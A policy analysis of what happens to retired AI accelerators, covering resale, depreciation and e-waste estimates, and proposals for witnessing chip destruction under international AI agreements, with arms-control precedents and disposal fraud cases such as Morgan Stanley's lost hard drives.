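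*Auto-Scaling Heterogeneous Neural Processing Units for Energy and Cost-Efficient LLM Serving* (2026) estimates, based on Google's TPUs, that manufacturing causes 70% to 98.7% of total emissions if operators replace chips every year. Keeping chips longer spreads the manufacturing emissions over more work, until the inefficiency of the old chips outweighs the benefit. For the workloads in the study, the best lifespan was at least three to six years.

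The difference comes partly from age, since the V100 is an eight-year-old design, and partly from how much carbon each study assigns to manufacturing. Cao and colleagues' figures for an H100's die and memory total about 34 kg of carbon dioxide. Running an H100 at 700 W on a grid that emits 400 g per kilowatt-hour would produce that much in about five days. On those numbers, the carbon case for keeping old chips is weak wherever electricity comes from fossil fuels. It is stronger for a three-year-old accelerator on a clean grid, especially if the studies have left out much of the carbon from making boards and servers.

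### The dispute over useful life

Investors also disagree about how long an accelerator is worth running, because the answer affects reported profits. Companies depreciate equipment, meaning they spread its cost over its expected useful life. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip with a four-year life, which adds $10,000 a year to the company's expenses. If the company assumes the same chip will last eight years, the annual expense halves and reported profits rise.

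Duprey (2026) reports in *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast* that Microsoft and Alphabet now assume lives of four to six years for certain kinds of server. Burry, an investor known for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, thinks this is too long because Nvidia brings out a new generation every 12 to 18 months. He estimates that large technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

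*What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) reported several replies from the research firm Alpine Macro. The firm said that better software had made the five-year-old A100 two to three times as fast as when it was new. It also said that inference demand was growing and that a larger number of older chips could often substitute for the latest ones. Finally, it pointed to China's demand for accelerators, including on the black market, though black-market demand adds to concerns about diversion. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a similar point about software in November 2026.

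Kshirsagar doesn't find the resale argument convincing. He thinks there are too few buyers for the number of chips Nvidia sells, and that new generations arrive before the market has absorbed the old ones. As evidence, he cites the price of renting an H100, which peaked at over $8 an hour but was only $2.10 in December 2025. By his account, rents had fallen to little more than operating costs.

That seems too pessimistic. A DGX H100 draws at most about 10.2 kW, or 1.3 kW per accelerator, so at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour the electricity costs about 13 cents an hour. Staff, buildings, cooling and networks cost more, but a rent of $2.10 leaves a good deal of money to cover them. Later rents also count against his view. In November 2026 Carmen Li, whose company Silicon Data tracks these prices, said that rents for certain older chips were rising, according to Duprey. Nvidia's finance chief said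 in August that its chips were "fully utilized across every cloud we serve". But this could change if Nvidia's new Vera Rubin generation eases the shortage.

Kshirsagar points out that a data center with a fixed electricity supply may earn several times as much from new chips as from old ones using the same power. Its operator will then want to remove the old chips even if they are still profitable, and an operator with spare power at another site might be glad to run them. This is probably an important reason why working accelerators reach the second-hand market at all.

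Used prices give another way to check the accounting. Cao and colleagues fitted eBay prices for the V100 and the 40 GB A100 to the curve

P(t) = P₀ · e^(−(t/τ)^β)

where P₀ is the launch price and t is the time since launch in months. The constant τ sets how long the decline takes, and a β above 1 means that it speeds up at first. They obtained τ = 48.3 and β = 2.43 for the V100, and τ = 61.7 and β = 4.66 for the A100. Here are the resulting prices next to the value in the accounts of a company that writes off the chip evenly over six years, all as a share of the original price:

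| Time since launch | Value in the accounts | V100, fitted price | A100, fitted price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 33% | 37% | 73% |
| 5 years | 17% | 18% | 42% |
| 6 years | 0% | 7% | 13% |

By this measure, six years was a reasonable assumption for both chips. But an operator retiring thousands of accelerators can't expect eBay prices. Cao and colleagues paid $215 each for V100s in May 2024, compared with about $700 on the curve. Nvidia also released new generations more slowly when these two chips came out, so they are weak evidence of how the B200 will age.

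Rajgopal warns that old chips can still work even if the accounting is wrong or the investment was poor. For a company such as Meta, which doesn't sell its chips, the resale price is only a rough check on what they are worth in use.

Depreciation can influence whether a company resells or shreds a chip. Suppose an operator paid $32,000 for an H100 and depreciates it evenly over six years. After three years, its book value is $16,000. Selling it for $18,500 would produce a $2,500 gain, whereas shredding it would produce a $16,000 loss. After six years, the book value is zero, so the operator would lose only the potential sale price by shredding it.

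### When the retirements will come

Re-Teck and Compliance Standards give different dates for the coming wave of retirements, mostly because their forecasts cover different machines. Linda Li of Re-Teck told Resource Recycling that the largest operators replace servers every three to five years. GPU deployments grew dramatically between 2022 and 2024, so Li expects the first large wave of retirements between 2026 and 2029. Compliance Standards expects servers installed between 2025 and 2027 to be retired between 2029 and 2031.

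The dates depend on how long operators keep the servers:

| Service life | Installed 2022–2024 | Installed 2025–2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | Retired 2025–2027 | Retired 2028–2030 |
| 4 years | Retired 2026–2028 | Retired 2029–2031 |
| 5 years | Retired 2027–2029 | Retired 2030–2032 |
| 6 years | Retired 2028–2030 | Retired 2031–2033 |

Compliance Standards' dates match a four-year life. If operators keep the machines for six years, the much larger wave expected from sales will not begin until about 2031. Dell alone booked $24.4 billion in AI server orders in one quarter of 2026, according to Daoud.

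The current shortage makes the later dates more likely, since operators have little reason to give up working chips they can't easily replace. Nvidia expects supply to remain tight until at least January 2028, when its 2028 fiscal year ends. Li expects staggered retirements rather than a single surge. Foreman, an industry speaker, was more cautious, telling Resource Recycling in August 2026, "We can't predict when it will come."

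Some of this equipment may never reach an independent contractor. Dell, HP and Lenovo increasingly offer hardware by subscription or lease, often with terms for returning it. Compliance Standards warns contractors that they will receive such equipment only if the manufacturer has chosen them as its partner. Returns to the manufacturer could help with tracking chips, because the manufacturer already knows the serial numbers.

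### Two estimates of AI e-waste

Supporters of reuse often cite a projection that AI could produce 5 million tonnes of electronic waste by 2030. That number is the upper end of a cumulative estimate from Wang and colleagues' 2024 study in *Nature Computational Science*. Science Media Centre Spain's *Generative AI expansion could create up to five million tonnes of e-waste* gives the full range as 1.2 to 5 million tonnes between 2020 and 2030. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Generative AI is creating looming e-waste challenges* (2024) reports the study's annual figures as 2,600 tonnes in 2023, rising to between 400,000 and 2.5 million tonnes in 2030. In the highest scenario, about half of the total would come in 2030.

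In February 2026, Alex de Vries-Gao, a data scientist at VU Amsterdam, gave a much lower estimate of 131 to 224.8 kilotonnes of e-waste a year from AI servers by 2030 (VU Amsterdam, *New estimate of AI e-waste*, 2026). Even that is about as much as all the e-waste of Denmark or Norway.

| | Wang and colleagues | De Vries-Gao |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Expected demand for computing | How many AI chips manufacturers can make |
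| Assumed server life | 3 years | 4 to 6 years |
| Servers that also do other work | Counted as AI hardware | Much AI work runs on shared equipment |
| Waste in 2030 alone | 400 to 2,500 kilotonnes | 131 to 224.8 kilotonnes |

Wang and colleagues estimated the number of servers from the amount of computing that generative AI might need. De Vries-Gao started with the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC's capacity for a packaging process called chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. Resource Recycling explains that all leading AI chips of recent years have gone through this process, so its capacity limits how many servers anyone can build.

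The new annual estimate is about 91% lower than the earlier one at the top of the range (224.8 versus 2,500) and 67% lower at the bottom (131 versus 400). Resource Recycling described it as a 90% cut, which is right only for the top. Comparing de Vries-Gao's annual figure with the cumulative 5 million tonnes would overstate the difference.

De Vries-Gao's method seems more reliable because it limits the number of discarded servers to the number that manufacturers could make. If servers last at least four years, most of those retiring in 2030 will have been in place by 2026, so his estimate doesn't depend much on forecasts of future production. His data are poor, though, because operators don't publish how many AI servers they have or how often they replace them.

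Either way, AI servers would make up a small share of global electronic waste. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026) cites a projection of 82 million tonnes worldwide in 2030. AI servers would contribute less than 0.3% of that on de Vries-Gao's estimate, and about 3% at the top of Wang and colleagues' range. Accelerators are only part of a server's weight, which also includes the chassis, power supplies and cooling. An owner who shredded the accelerators and reused or recycled everything else would add little to the total.

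Wang and colleagues also estimated that using servers for one more year would avoid 62% of the waste. Moving equipment to other kinds of work and reusing parts such as GPUs and CPUs would avoid 42%, according to *Garbage Out*, the education company DeepLearning.AI's summary of the study. Some of the 62% is probably waste that is delayed rather than prevented. If installations double every year, keeping servers for four years instead of three will halve the number retired each year, but the remaining servers will still become waste later. The lasting benefit depends on whether an old server replaces a new one that somebody would otherwise have built, and during a shortage operators may run both.

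### What operators and other companies do

Large operators say they prefer reuse, and Google and Microsoft do reuse or resell millions of parts, though those totals aren't specific to accelerators.

Google kept its TPUs in its own data centers for most of their history and rented out time on them, so no ordinary second-hand market developed. According to Ma, Alpine Macro's analysts wrote that Google was still running seven- to eight-year-old TPUs at full capacity. This is a strong example of reuse, and the custody record has to list only one holder. Outside buyers would have trouble using a retired TPU without Google's software and networking. Rajgopal notes that specialized equipment can be worth far less to a buyer than to its owner because nobody else needs it. Google would therefore give up less money by destroying its old chips than an owner of H100s would.

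Blancco, which sells data erasure software, questioned 1,460 managers at large organizations in regulated industries for its 2026 survey. According to Resource Recycling, 44% of the data center assets that these organizations destroyed still worked. The average age at destruction was about three years and eight months. About 77% of respondents said they preferred reuse, but 56% called data security a major barrier to meeting their environmental goals.

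The term "data center assets" covers drives and much else besides accelerators, so the survey doesn't show how many working H100s are shredded. It does suggest that fear of data leaks is a common motive for destruction. That fear is mostly unfounded for accelerators, which keep almost no customer data. A company that shreds a whole server to protect the data on its ten drives may also be destroying eight accelerators.

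Even for drives, cost is a weak reason for the largest firms to choose destruction over reuse. Kees Baldé, who studies electronic waste at a United Nations research institute, says in Scientific American's *Generative AI Is Poised to Worsen the E-Waste Crisis* that big technology companies can afford both to erase data and to dispose of their equipment properly.

### More owners and more chances of loss

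The main objection to reuse is that every resale adds another custodian who might lose the chip, sell it carelessly or stop keeping records. If each handover carried a 2% chance of losing track of a module, about 89% of modules would still be on record after six handovers, and three or four of the 32 modules from the example rack would be missing. In practice, a company is more likely to lose track of an entire batch than of scattered modules. An owner who crushes the modules before they leave the building avoids nearly all of these handovers.

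Among the organizations in Blancco's survey that had suffered a data leak, 42% blamed lost devices and 25% blamed stolen ones. Most of these devices were not accelerators, but an accelerator is valuable for its size and would be tempting to steal.

Defenders of reuse can reply that a sale is a good occasion to make a record. The seller and buyer have to agree on what is being sold, and an H100 worth $18,500 justifies scanning a serial number and checking who the buyer is. A seller can refuse unknown brokers, sell only to companies that will run the chips themselves, and ask for a promise to report any later sale. Shredding an accelerator leaves nothing that a later buyer could check against the record. A university or small company that buys a used H100 in its own country also doesn't have to buy a new one.

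This reply is strongest while the chips are expensive. A V100 now sells for about $60 in bulk, and few sellers would spend much on tracking one. Export controls give them little reason to. The V100 performs 125 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance is 125 × 16 = 2,000, well below the 4,800 at which the main US licence requirement begins. The A100 is above that threshold, at 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its 40 GB version sold for about $1,900 in March 2026, and if Cao and colleagues' curve holds, the price will be under $300 a year later. The A100 would then be cheap enough for sellers to treat as surplus, but exporters would still need a licence to send it to China.

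Owners can get many of the benefits of reuse without selling their old accelerators. They can move them to inference, as Jean Zay's operators move theirs to lighter duties, or rent them out. Kshirsagar observes that for most buyers, renting a GPU is much the same as buying a used one. The customer gets the computing power, and the chip stays where it is, with one owner responsible for it. Keeping old accelerators doesn't work for an operator that needs the space and electricity for newer machines, unless it has another site.

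Reuse also only delays destruction. An accelerator that leaves a large data center after four years might work until it is ten, so someone has to keep its record up to date for another six years, possibly through several sales and a bankruptcy. By then its owner may be a small firm, and the accelerator may be worth less than it would cost to prove it was destroyed.

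## The case for treating retired chips as working until their destruction is witnessed

Researchers who design international agreements on AI would put the burden of proof on the owner. They would count a retired chip as working, even if it is broken, until someone independent has overseen its destruction. They are concerned about careless recyclers, but also about governments and companies that might report chips as scrapped and secretly keep using them.

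### The draft agreement's destruction clause

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give the clearest version of this rule in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers AI far more capable than humans a threat to human survival. Under their draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans the largest AI training runs and keeps most AI chips in monitored facilities. No government has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will doesn't yet exist.

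Article V, paragraph 7 deals with broken, defective, surplus and otherwise decommissioned chips:

- They count as functional until the coalition's technical body, which would run the agreement day to day, has coordinated certification of their destruction.
- Nobody may destroy AI chips without oversight.
- Whoever destroys them must use a method that the technical body has approved, and a destruction certificate goes to that body.
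- Nobody may salvage or resell their components unless the technical body expressly allows it.

The clause depends on each country keeping a register of its chips. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country would have to list every cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s. The list would give the chips' location, type, quantity, connections and, where available, serial numbers. The country would have to update it at least every 90 days. Anyone who wanted to move chips would have to give at least 14 days' notice and wait for approval, and inspectors could watch the move.

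Suppose the operator of the four-server rack finds that three of its 32 H100s no longer work. It can sell the other 29 to an operator in any member country, because the draft presumes approval for such transfers. The buyer's country then adds them to its own register. The three broken modules stay on the first register as working chips, however long they are stored. Sending them to a shredder requires another 14 days' notice, and only a destruction certificate removes them from the register.

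If retired chips count as working until their destruction is witnessed, a disposal contractor storing 17 broken H100s would hold a covered cluster. Its warehouse would have to become a declared facility, open to inspectors.

The draft leaves the methods of destruction to an unwritten annex, which would have to specify how thoroughly to break a chip and how a witness could identify it. The draft also has no deadline for destroying a chip, and its treatment of small owners is unclear. Paragraph 2 lets them keep up to 16 H100-equivalents without monitoring, but paragraph 7 has no such exemption. Read literally, paragraph 7 would require oversight for a university to throw away one dead H100.

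Scher and colleagues chose the 16-chip limit partly because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so individuals rarely own that many. Used chips weaken this argument because they can exceed the limit for far less money. The cluster of 128 second-hand V100s that Cao and colleagues built has a total processing performance of 128 × 2,000 = 256,000, just over the draft's limit of 253,184, and would have cost $22,000 by March 2026. As old chips become cheaper, more small owners will have clusters over the limit.

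### Why someone might falsely report destruction

Inspectors can't check every chip, so most proposals rely on sampling. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that governments keep a directory of who owns each chip and that inspectors ask owners to produce chips chosen at random. A missing chip is evidence of cheating unless the owner can say it was destroyed, and an owner could say that about any chip. The paper proposes investigating any owner who reports losing or destroying an unusually large number.

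Ordinary breakdowns could hide many false reports, however. The think tank CNAS (2023) estimated that about 5% of data center AI chips fail each year. It multiplied the A100's rated failure rate by five, because GPUs in an older supercomputer had failed about five times as often as their rating implied. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, so a 5% failure rate would mean about a million broken chips a year. The true rate may well be lower, since Cao and colleagues saw only one of their 128 GPUs fail in a year, but even 1% would mean about 200,000.

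If one in a thousand of those million reports were false, 1,000 chips would go missing. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the draft's training-run limit of 10²⁴ operations. At the same efficiency, 1,000 H100s would need about 12 days. They would also be hard to find because, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centers above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. Disposal could therefore be the last good chance to notice that the chips are missing.

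Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if governments track all new chips, they need to search for hidden ones only when an agreement begins. This is true only if no tracked chip can be hidden later, and a false destruction report is one way to hide a chip. Their comparison of eight proposals has categories for factory inspections, chip registries and illegal trade, but none for decommissioning.

The rule also can't cover chips that were never registered. The count that Koopmanschap and Barten cite traces 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, 1.12 million to China in general, and the remaining 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. If an unknown owner scraps a chip, or claims to, the register has no entry for it to keep open.

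### Baker's elimination facilities

Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), published two years before the draft, describes a hypothetical treaty under which owners may keep data center AI chips only in factories, data centers, storage sites and "elimination facilities", or in transit between them for a limited time. An elimination facility destroys chips that nobody will use again, for example to recycle their metals.

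Baker considers the possibility that someone reports melting chips but diverts them instead. To detect this, inspectors would be present while staff followed a specified procedure, and unattended cameras would record the site. The same would apply to chipmaking machines. Baker presents this to illustrate how nuclear methods could carry over to AI, and explicitly not as a policy suggestion.

With dedicated facilities, the chips travel to the inspectors, who don't have to visit thousands of data centers and scrapyards. The journey then becomes the weak point, so Baker proposes video surveillance throughout transit, GPS devices, and security for the vehicles.

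Baker's alternative is to store old chips until they are unusable or obsolete, so that it no longer matters much whether their destruction is genuine. That could take a long time. Cao and colleagues' V100s, a design from 2017, could still run a large model, though slowly. Storage would work especially badly under the 2025 draft, because it also restricts research into faster and more efficient AI chips, which would keep old chips useful for much longer.

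### Where other tracking proposals stop

Many plans for tracking chips concentrate on sales and transfers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each powerful chip a cryptographic identifier at the factory. A central registry would record its owners, declared uses and transfers, and certified third parties would audit the sites that hold high-risk chips. The paper's chain-of-custody plan details how a chip passes between owners but has no rule for destroying it.

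In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) propose checks that would be possible within about a year. One is to trace a random sample of exported chips through contracts, shipping papers and warehouse records, from the manufacturer until they arrive at the final facility. They consider this useful mainly against unsophisticated smugglers, because documents are easy to forge and most resales happen beyond the original exporter's reach.

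Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a registry that follows advanced chips "from fabrication to data centre to destruction". It could begin with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. If someone diverts a chip, its last recorded holder is responsible, so a contractor that certified an H100 as destroyed would be liable if the chip turned up in a smuggler's server. But somebody would first have to find the chip and read its identifier, and Belfield gives no procedure for checking a destruction report when the contractor files it.

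*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also includes destruction in its registry and compares the arrangement to how inspectors account for nuclear material. Chips should be easier to account for in one respect, because they are separate items that can each carry a number, while uranium can be a powder that inspectors have to weigh and sample.

An earlier report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), proposes that inspectors count the chips in each data center and install cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips don't leave. A technician who carried out a broken module would then have to explain it. Paragraph 7 of the 2025 draft adds a rule for what happens next. Among these proposals, only Baker's is comparably specific about the end of a chip's life.

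### Precedents from arms control and military disposal

Governments have watched each other destroy weapons for a century. How much their experience helps with chips depends on whether the weapons were large, easy to count and hard to substitute, and whether chips share those traits.

| Object | Size | Number | How hard to substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships scrapped under the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty | Over 10,000 tons each | Dozens, listed by name | Very hard: a new one takes years in a visible shipyard |
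| Missiles and bombers under the INF and START I treaties | Many meters long | Thousands | Hard: a new one needs a factory that the other side can watch |
| Chemical weapons | From artillery shells to one-ton containers | Over 70,000 tonnes of declared chemicals | Easier: a fairly modest plant can make more |
| US military surplus | From circuit cards to aircraft | Millions of items | Varies |
| AI accelerators | A module that one person can carry | About 20 million | Hard to manufacture, but easy to swap for a dummy or another module |

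START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, had separate elimination procedures for each kind of weapon. For a heavy bomber, crews cut the tail from the fuselage, removed the wings, cut the fuselage in two, and left the pieces in the open for 90 days so that the other side's satellites could photograph them. A bomber is too big to fake or to take away unnoticed. Satellites can't see an accelerator, so a witness to its destruction would have to be in the room or trust a camera.

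The 1987 INF Treaty banned an entire class of missiles and led to the elimination of more than 2,600 of them, but the owner could first remove and keep the nuclear warhead and guidance equipment. START I limited warheads by counting the missiles and bombers that carried them, and nobody had to prove that a warhead had been dismantled. Under both treaties, inspectors verified the destruction of delivery systems but not of the smaller, valuable parts they carried. A server corresponds to the missile and its accelerators to the guidance equipment, so these precedents are better evidence that governments could verify the scrapping of racks than of individual chips.

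Countries can disagree about what counts as destroyed even when the objects are large. Baker reports that in 2001 Russia disputed whether the United States had destroyed enough of the stages of one type of missile. The chip annex would need to prevent a similar dispute over, say, a module with a cracked circuit board and an intact die.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer match because the weapons it covers were small and numerous. It defines destruction by the result. Chemicals must become unsuitable for weapons in an essentially irreversible way, and munitions must become permanently unusable. International inspectors stay at a destruction plant while it operates. In July 2023 the United States finished destroying the last declared stockpile, 11 years after the treaty's extended deadline. Countries also declared 97 production facilities, and inspectors have verified the destruction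 of most of them, according to Scher and colleagues.

Syria showed the limits of this approach. Inspectors verified the destruction of the chemical weapons that it declared after joining the treaty in 2013, yet investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin in 2017. Inspectors could witness the destruction only of weapons that Syria had declared, and its declaration was incomplete. A chip agreement would have the same problem if countries left chips off their first registers.

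Disposal controls on small electronics can fail even when no negotiation with a rival is involved, as they have in the US military. The Defense Department gives each item a demilitarization code, which specifies whether disposal staff should destroy it, disable its key parts or sell it as it is. In 2006 undercover investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, bought body armor inserts, missile radar test sets and 12 microcircuits for the F-14 fighter, which Iran still flew, from sellers who were supposed to screen out such items. Posing as contractors, the investigators also entered two warehouses and left unquestioned with about $1.1 million worth of equipment. In 2017 the office posed as a fictitious federal agency and obtained more than 100 controlled items worth about $1.2 million.

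In these cases the property never reached the shredders, because staff had classified it wrongly or handed it to the wrong person. AI accelerators would be easier to classify than the military's enormous variety of goods, since a short list of models would cover most of them. But they would pass through just as many hands, and they are much more like F-14 microcircuits than bombers.

The Department of Energy's *General Destruction Certificate* is for property that is not on the official list of munitions, so a chip owner might have to complete a similar form. The signer certifies that the items were destroyed or made useless for their intended purpose, according to an approved plan named on the form. The signer must be a US citizen who performed or witnessed the destruction, and can work for the government or a contractor. The form allows verification in person, by photograph, by video, or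 by "verbal or email correspondence".

Stating the method is useful because readers can give less weight to a certificate that rests on an email. But the person who ran the shredder can also sign the form, which falls well short of having an independent witness. The form has fields for a property number, manufacturer, model or description, and quantity, but no separate space for serial numbers. An entry such as "H100 module, 32" could be acceptable without identifying which 32 modules were destroyed.

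Owners could also show inspectors dummies. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, after shipping the real servers, the men allegedly prepared non-working replicas with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers to show inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether equipment works. That is sensible in a data center but much less helpful at a shredder, where the owner can say the chip is there because it's broken.

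### Cost and lost reuse

Avellar and Grunewald consider on-site inspections effective but too labor-intensive for routine use. BIS, the US export control office, has a small budget and outdated technology, although the administration has requested $450 million for it in fiscal year 2027. For comparison, CNAS estimated in 2023 that checking 500 exported chips a year would cost about $10.9 million, nearly all of it fixed.

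Elimination facilities would make inspections cheaper by bringing the chips together. At two minutes each, a million broken chips would take about 33,000 hours to inspect, or the work of 19 full-time inspectors for a year. If the United States and China each sent an inspector to watch every chip, they would need 38 in total. CNAS assumes that a government employee costs about $300,000 a year with overheads, so the inspectors would cost about $11 million, or $11 per chip. Travel, secure transport and waiting time could easily multiply that. The cost would still be small for an H100 worth $18,500 but large for a V100 worth $60, so an agreement might sensibly exempt the oldest chips.

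Inspectors could reduce the work further by closely examining only a random sample of modules before destruction. If 1,000 of a million modules were dummies, checking about 2,300 at random would give a 90% chance of finding at least one. This assumes that inspectors can recognize a dummy and that the owner delivers every module, since sampling the delivered modules can't detect missing ones.

Refurbishers worry instead that the rule would lead to the destruction of chips that still work. The draft doesn't require this. An operator can keep its old accelerators or sell them within the coalition, and the draft would allow limits on new production, which would make old chips more valuable. Scher and colleagues considered destroying existing chips so that a country that broke the agreement would need longer to build a dangerous system. They didn't think the gain was clearly worth the loss, because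 they expect monitoring to work.

The draft would burden refurbishers, though. Sales to countries outside the coalition would face a presumption of denial, and a technician would need permission to repair one module with parts from another. The ban on salvage exists because two broken modules might yield one that works, but it also covers parts with no computing power, such as heat sinks. The technical body could authorize the salvage of such parts in advance.

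*The Closing Window* (2026) recommends limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and offering them cloud access instead, because chips spread among many owners are hard to bring back under control. This would greatly reduce the number of places where a chip could be retired unobserved. It would also close much of the second-hand market, so the universities and small companies that buy there would have to rent computing power instead.

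### Secrecy and legal authority

Companies rarely publish how many accelerators they own, and the draft would require a list of nearly all of them, with locations. Baker replies that governments have accepted more sensitive disclosures. Nearly all countries disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the locations of nuclear weapon bases. These precedents suggest that such disclosure is possible, but those governments feared nuclear war. Baker concedes that governments are probably less willing to accept burdensome verification for AI, at least until its risks seem more pressing.

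Destruction should reveal less than other kinds of inspection, since an unplugged accelerator holds almost no data. The main exception is a company's own chip design, such as a TPU, which it may not want a rival country's inspectors to examine closely. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors at missile factories could weigh vehicles leaving the site and x-ray some of them, but they couldn't look inside the trucks or enter the site. A chip owner could likewise deliver its modules in closed boxes, but the less inspectors may examine, the easier it is to send in a dummy.

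The United States would also need new legal powers. BIS regulates exports and later transfers of exported goods, which doesn't cover an American company shredding its own chips in the United States. Avellar and Grunewald note that the general recordkeeping rules don't require even exporters to keep inventory logs. BIS does require these logs from data centers in its Validated End User program, which must also report twice a year. BIS has no system for accrediting outside auditors, who could otherwise do much of the witnessing.

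Scher and colleagues answer with examples of Congress passing laws to carry out treaties. In 1998, after the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed a law covering private chemical companies. It also amended the Clean Air Act to ban chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Government inspectors already work inside private businesses. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission places two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and slaughterhouses can't operate without federal inspectors on site. If the government had to take chips from their owners, it could use its constitutional power to take private property for public purposes with compensation.

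Baker recommends starting with a limited system, since the strongest nuclear inspections all grew out of weaker ones. For accelerators, BIS could begin with the chips it licenses for export. It already attaches conditions to licences, and could require buyers to keep an inventory and have an approved auditor watch the destruction of any chip they scrap. A rack that an American operator retires at home would remain outside the rule until Congress passed a law to cover it.

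## Does a certificate show that equipment was destroyed?

When an American operator retires a rack in the United States, no government inspector watches, so the contractor's certificate is often the only evidence that the equipment was destroyed. Courts and regulators have sometimes compared such certificates with what happened. In the best-documented case, the investment bank Morgan Stanley received supposed certificates of destruction for hard drives that its contractor had sold with customers' data still on them. It was clear from the text of the documents that they certified something other than destruction.

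### Morgan Stanley's missing hard drives

In 2016 Morgan Stanley's wealth management business cleared out two data centers, in Poughkeepsie, New York, and Columbus, Ohio. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Morgan Stanley Smith Barney LLC* (2022), the US Securities and Exchange Commission order that settled the case. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings.

The bank gave the job to a moving company. *Morgan Stanley pays millions more in wake of ITAD mishaps* (Paben, 2022) identifies it from court documents as Triple Crown, of New York. Triple Crown had no experience destroying data, and the bank knew it was strictly a mover. The mover had bid jointly with an e-waste firm that could do the work, but the bank formally approved only Triple Crown. Customers who later sued alleged that the bank had canceled a contract with IBM for this kind of work to save about $100,000.

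The job covered about 4,900 devices. Many held no data, but 53 storage arrays contained roughly 1,000 hard drives, and some devices held unencrypted customer records. Under the contract, the e-waste firm would wipe the equipment and resell it. The bank would get 60% to 70% of the proceeds, along with inventories of the equipment and what happened to it, and certificates for anything the firm destroyed.

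This worked for a short time. The e-waste firm logged the devices in a database that the bank could open at any time, wiped the ones it sold and issued certificates for the ones it destroyed. Then Triple Crown stopped using the firm and began selling drives to another company, AnythingIT, without telling the bank. AnythingIT could destroy data, but Triple Crown never asked it to, and AnythingIT understood that the drives had already been wiped. It issued "certificates of indemnification", which recorded only that it had taken possession of the equipment and assumed the risk of loss. Triple Crown emailed these to the bank and called them certificates of destruction, and the bank didn't review them.

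AnythingIT resold the equipment to a Florida company, KruseCom, which destroyed some of it and sold the rest through an online auction site, according to the bank's court filings. On October 25, 2017, an IT consultant in Oklahoma emailed the bank to report buying some of the drives online and being able to read the bank's data on them. The consultant suggested that the bank at least get "some kind of verification of data destruction" from the companies it sold to.

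The bank bought those drives back and started an investigation. In July 2020 it notified about 15 million customers. In June 2021 it recovered another 14 drives, 13 of which held at least 140,000 pieces of personal information between them. Most of the drives were still missing when the SEC issued its order in September 2022.

The bank had many chances to discover the problem earlier:

| What happened | A check that would have exposed it |
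|---|---|
| The bank hired a mover to destroy data | Ask for evidence that the mover had done this before |
| Triple Crown dropped the e-waste firm, and the database fell out of use | Log in and compare the entries with the equipment that had left |
| The e-waste firm's certificates stopped coming | Compare the certificates with the list of devices |
| The bank received no resale money | Ask for the 60% to 70% share |
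| Certificates of indemnification arrived with AnythingIT's logo on them | Read one |
| Triple Crown billed for wiping that nobody had done | Ask for a wiping record for each drive before paying |
| In March 2017 the bank learned of problems with Triple Crown's records | Review Triple Crown's other jobs |

None of these checks needed an inspector or much technical knowledge. The unclaimed resale money is probably the strangest item on the list, since the bank had a financial reason to ask about it. Meanwhile, the bank rated Triple Crown's remaining risk as "moderate" in 2015 and 2016 and "low" in May 2017, two months after it learned of the problems with records.

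The SEC's penalty was $35 million. A $60 million fine from the Treasury Department and a $68.2 million customer settlement brought the total to over $163 million by Paben's count, or about 1,600 times the saving that the customers alleged.

### Executive Recycling and Total Reclaim

Morgan Stanley could have found the problem in its own paperwork. Customers of two American recyclers had less chance of detecting a problem, because the recyclers' owners hid where the equipment was going. These customers relied mainly on promises and reports rather than certificates of destruction, but a dishonest contractor could deceive an accelerator owner in the same ways.

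Executive Recycling, in Colorado, promised local governments, a school district and other customers that it would keep their old electronics in the United States and destroy them completely, but it sold many of them to brokers for export to Hong Kong and China. The appeals court opinion in *United States of America v. Brandon Richter* (McHugh, 2015) describes more than 300 exports between 2005 and 2008. The company's five largest overseas brokers paid it over $1.9 million and took 142,917 cathode ray tubes, the leaded-glass displays from old monitors and televisions.

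The television program *60 Minutes* exposed the company by featuring a shipment of broken tubes to Hong Kong. The Environmental Protection Agency then asked for three years of shipping records, but chief executive Brandon Richter supplied only a few. They included the record for the televised shipment, which someone had altered. A later search found the shredded original.

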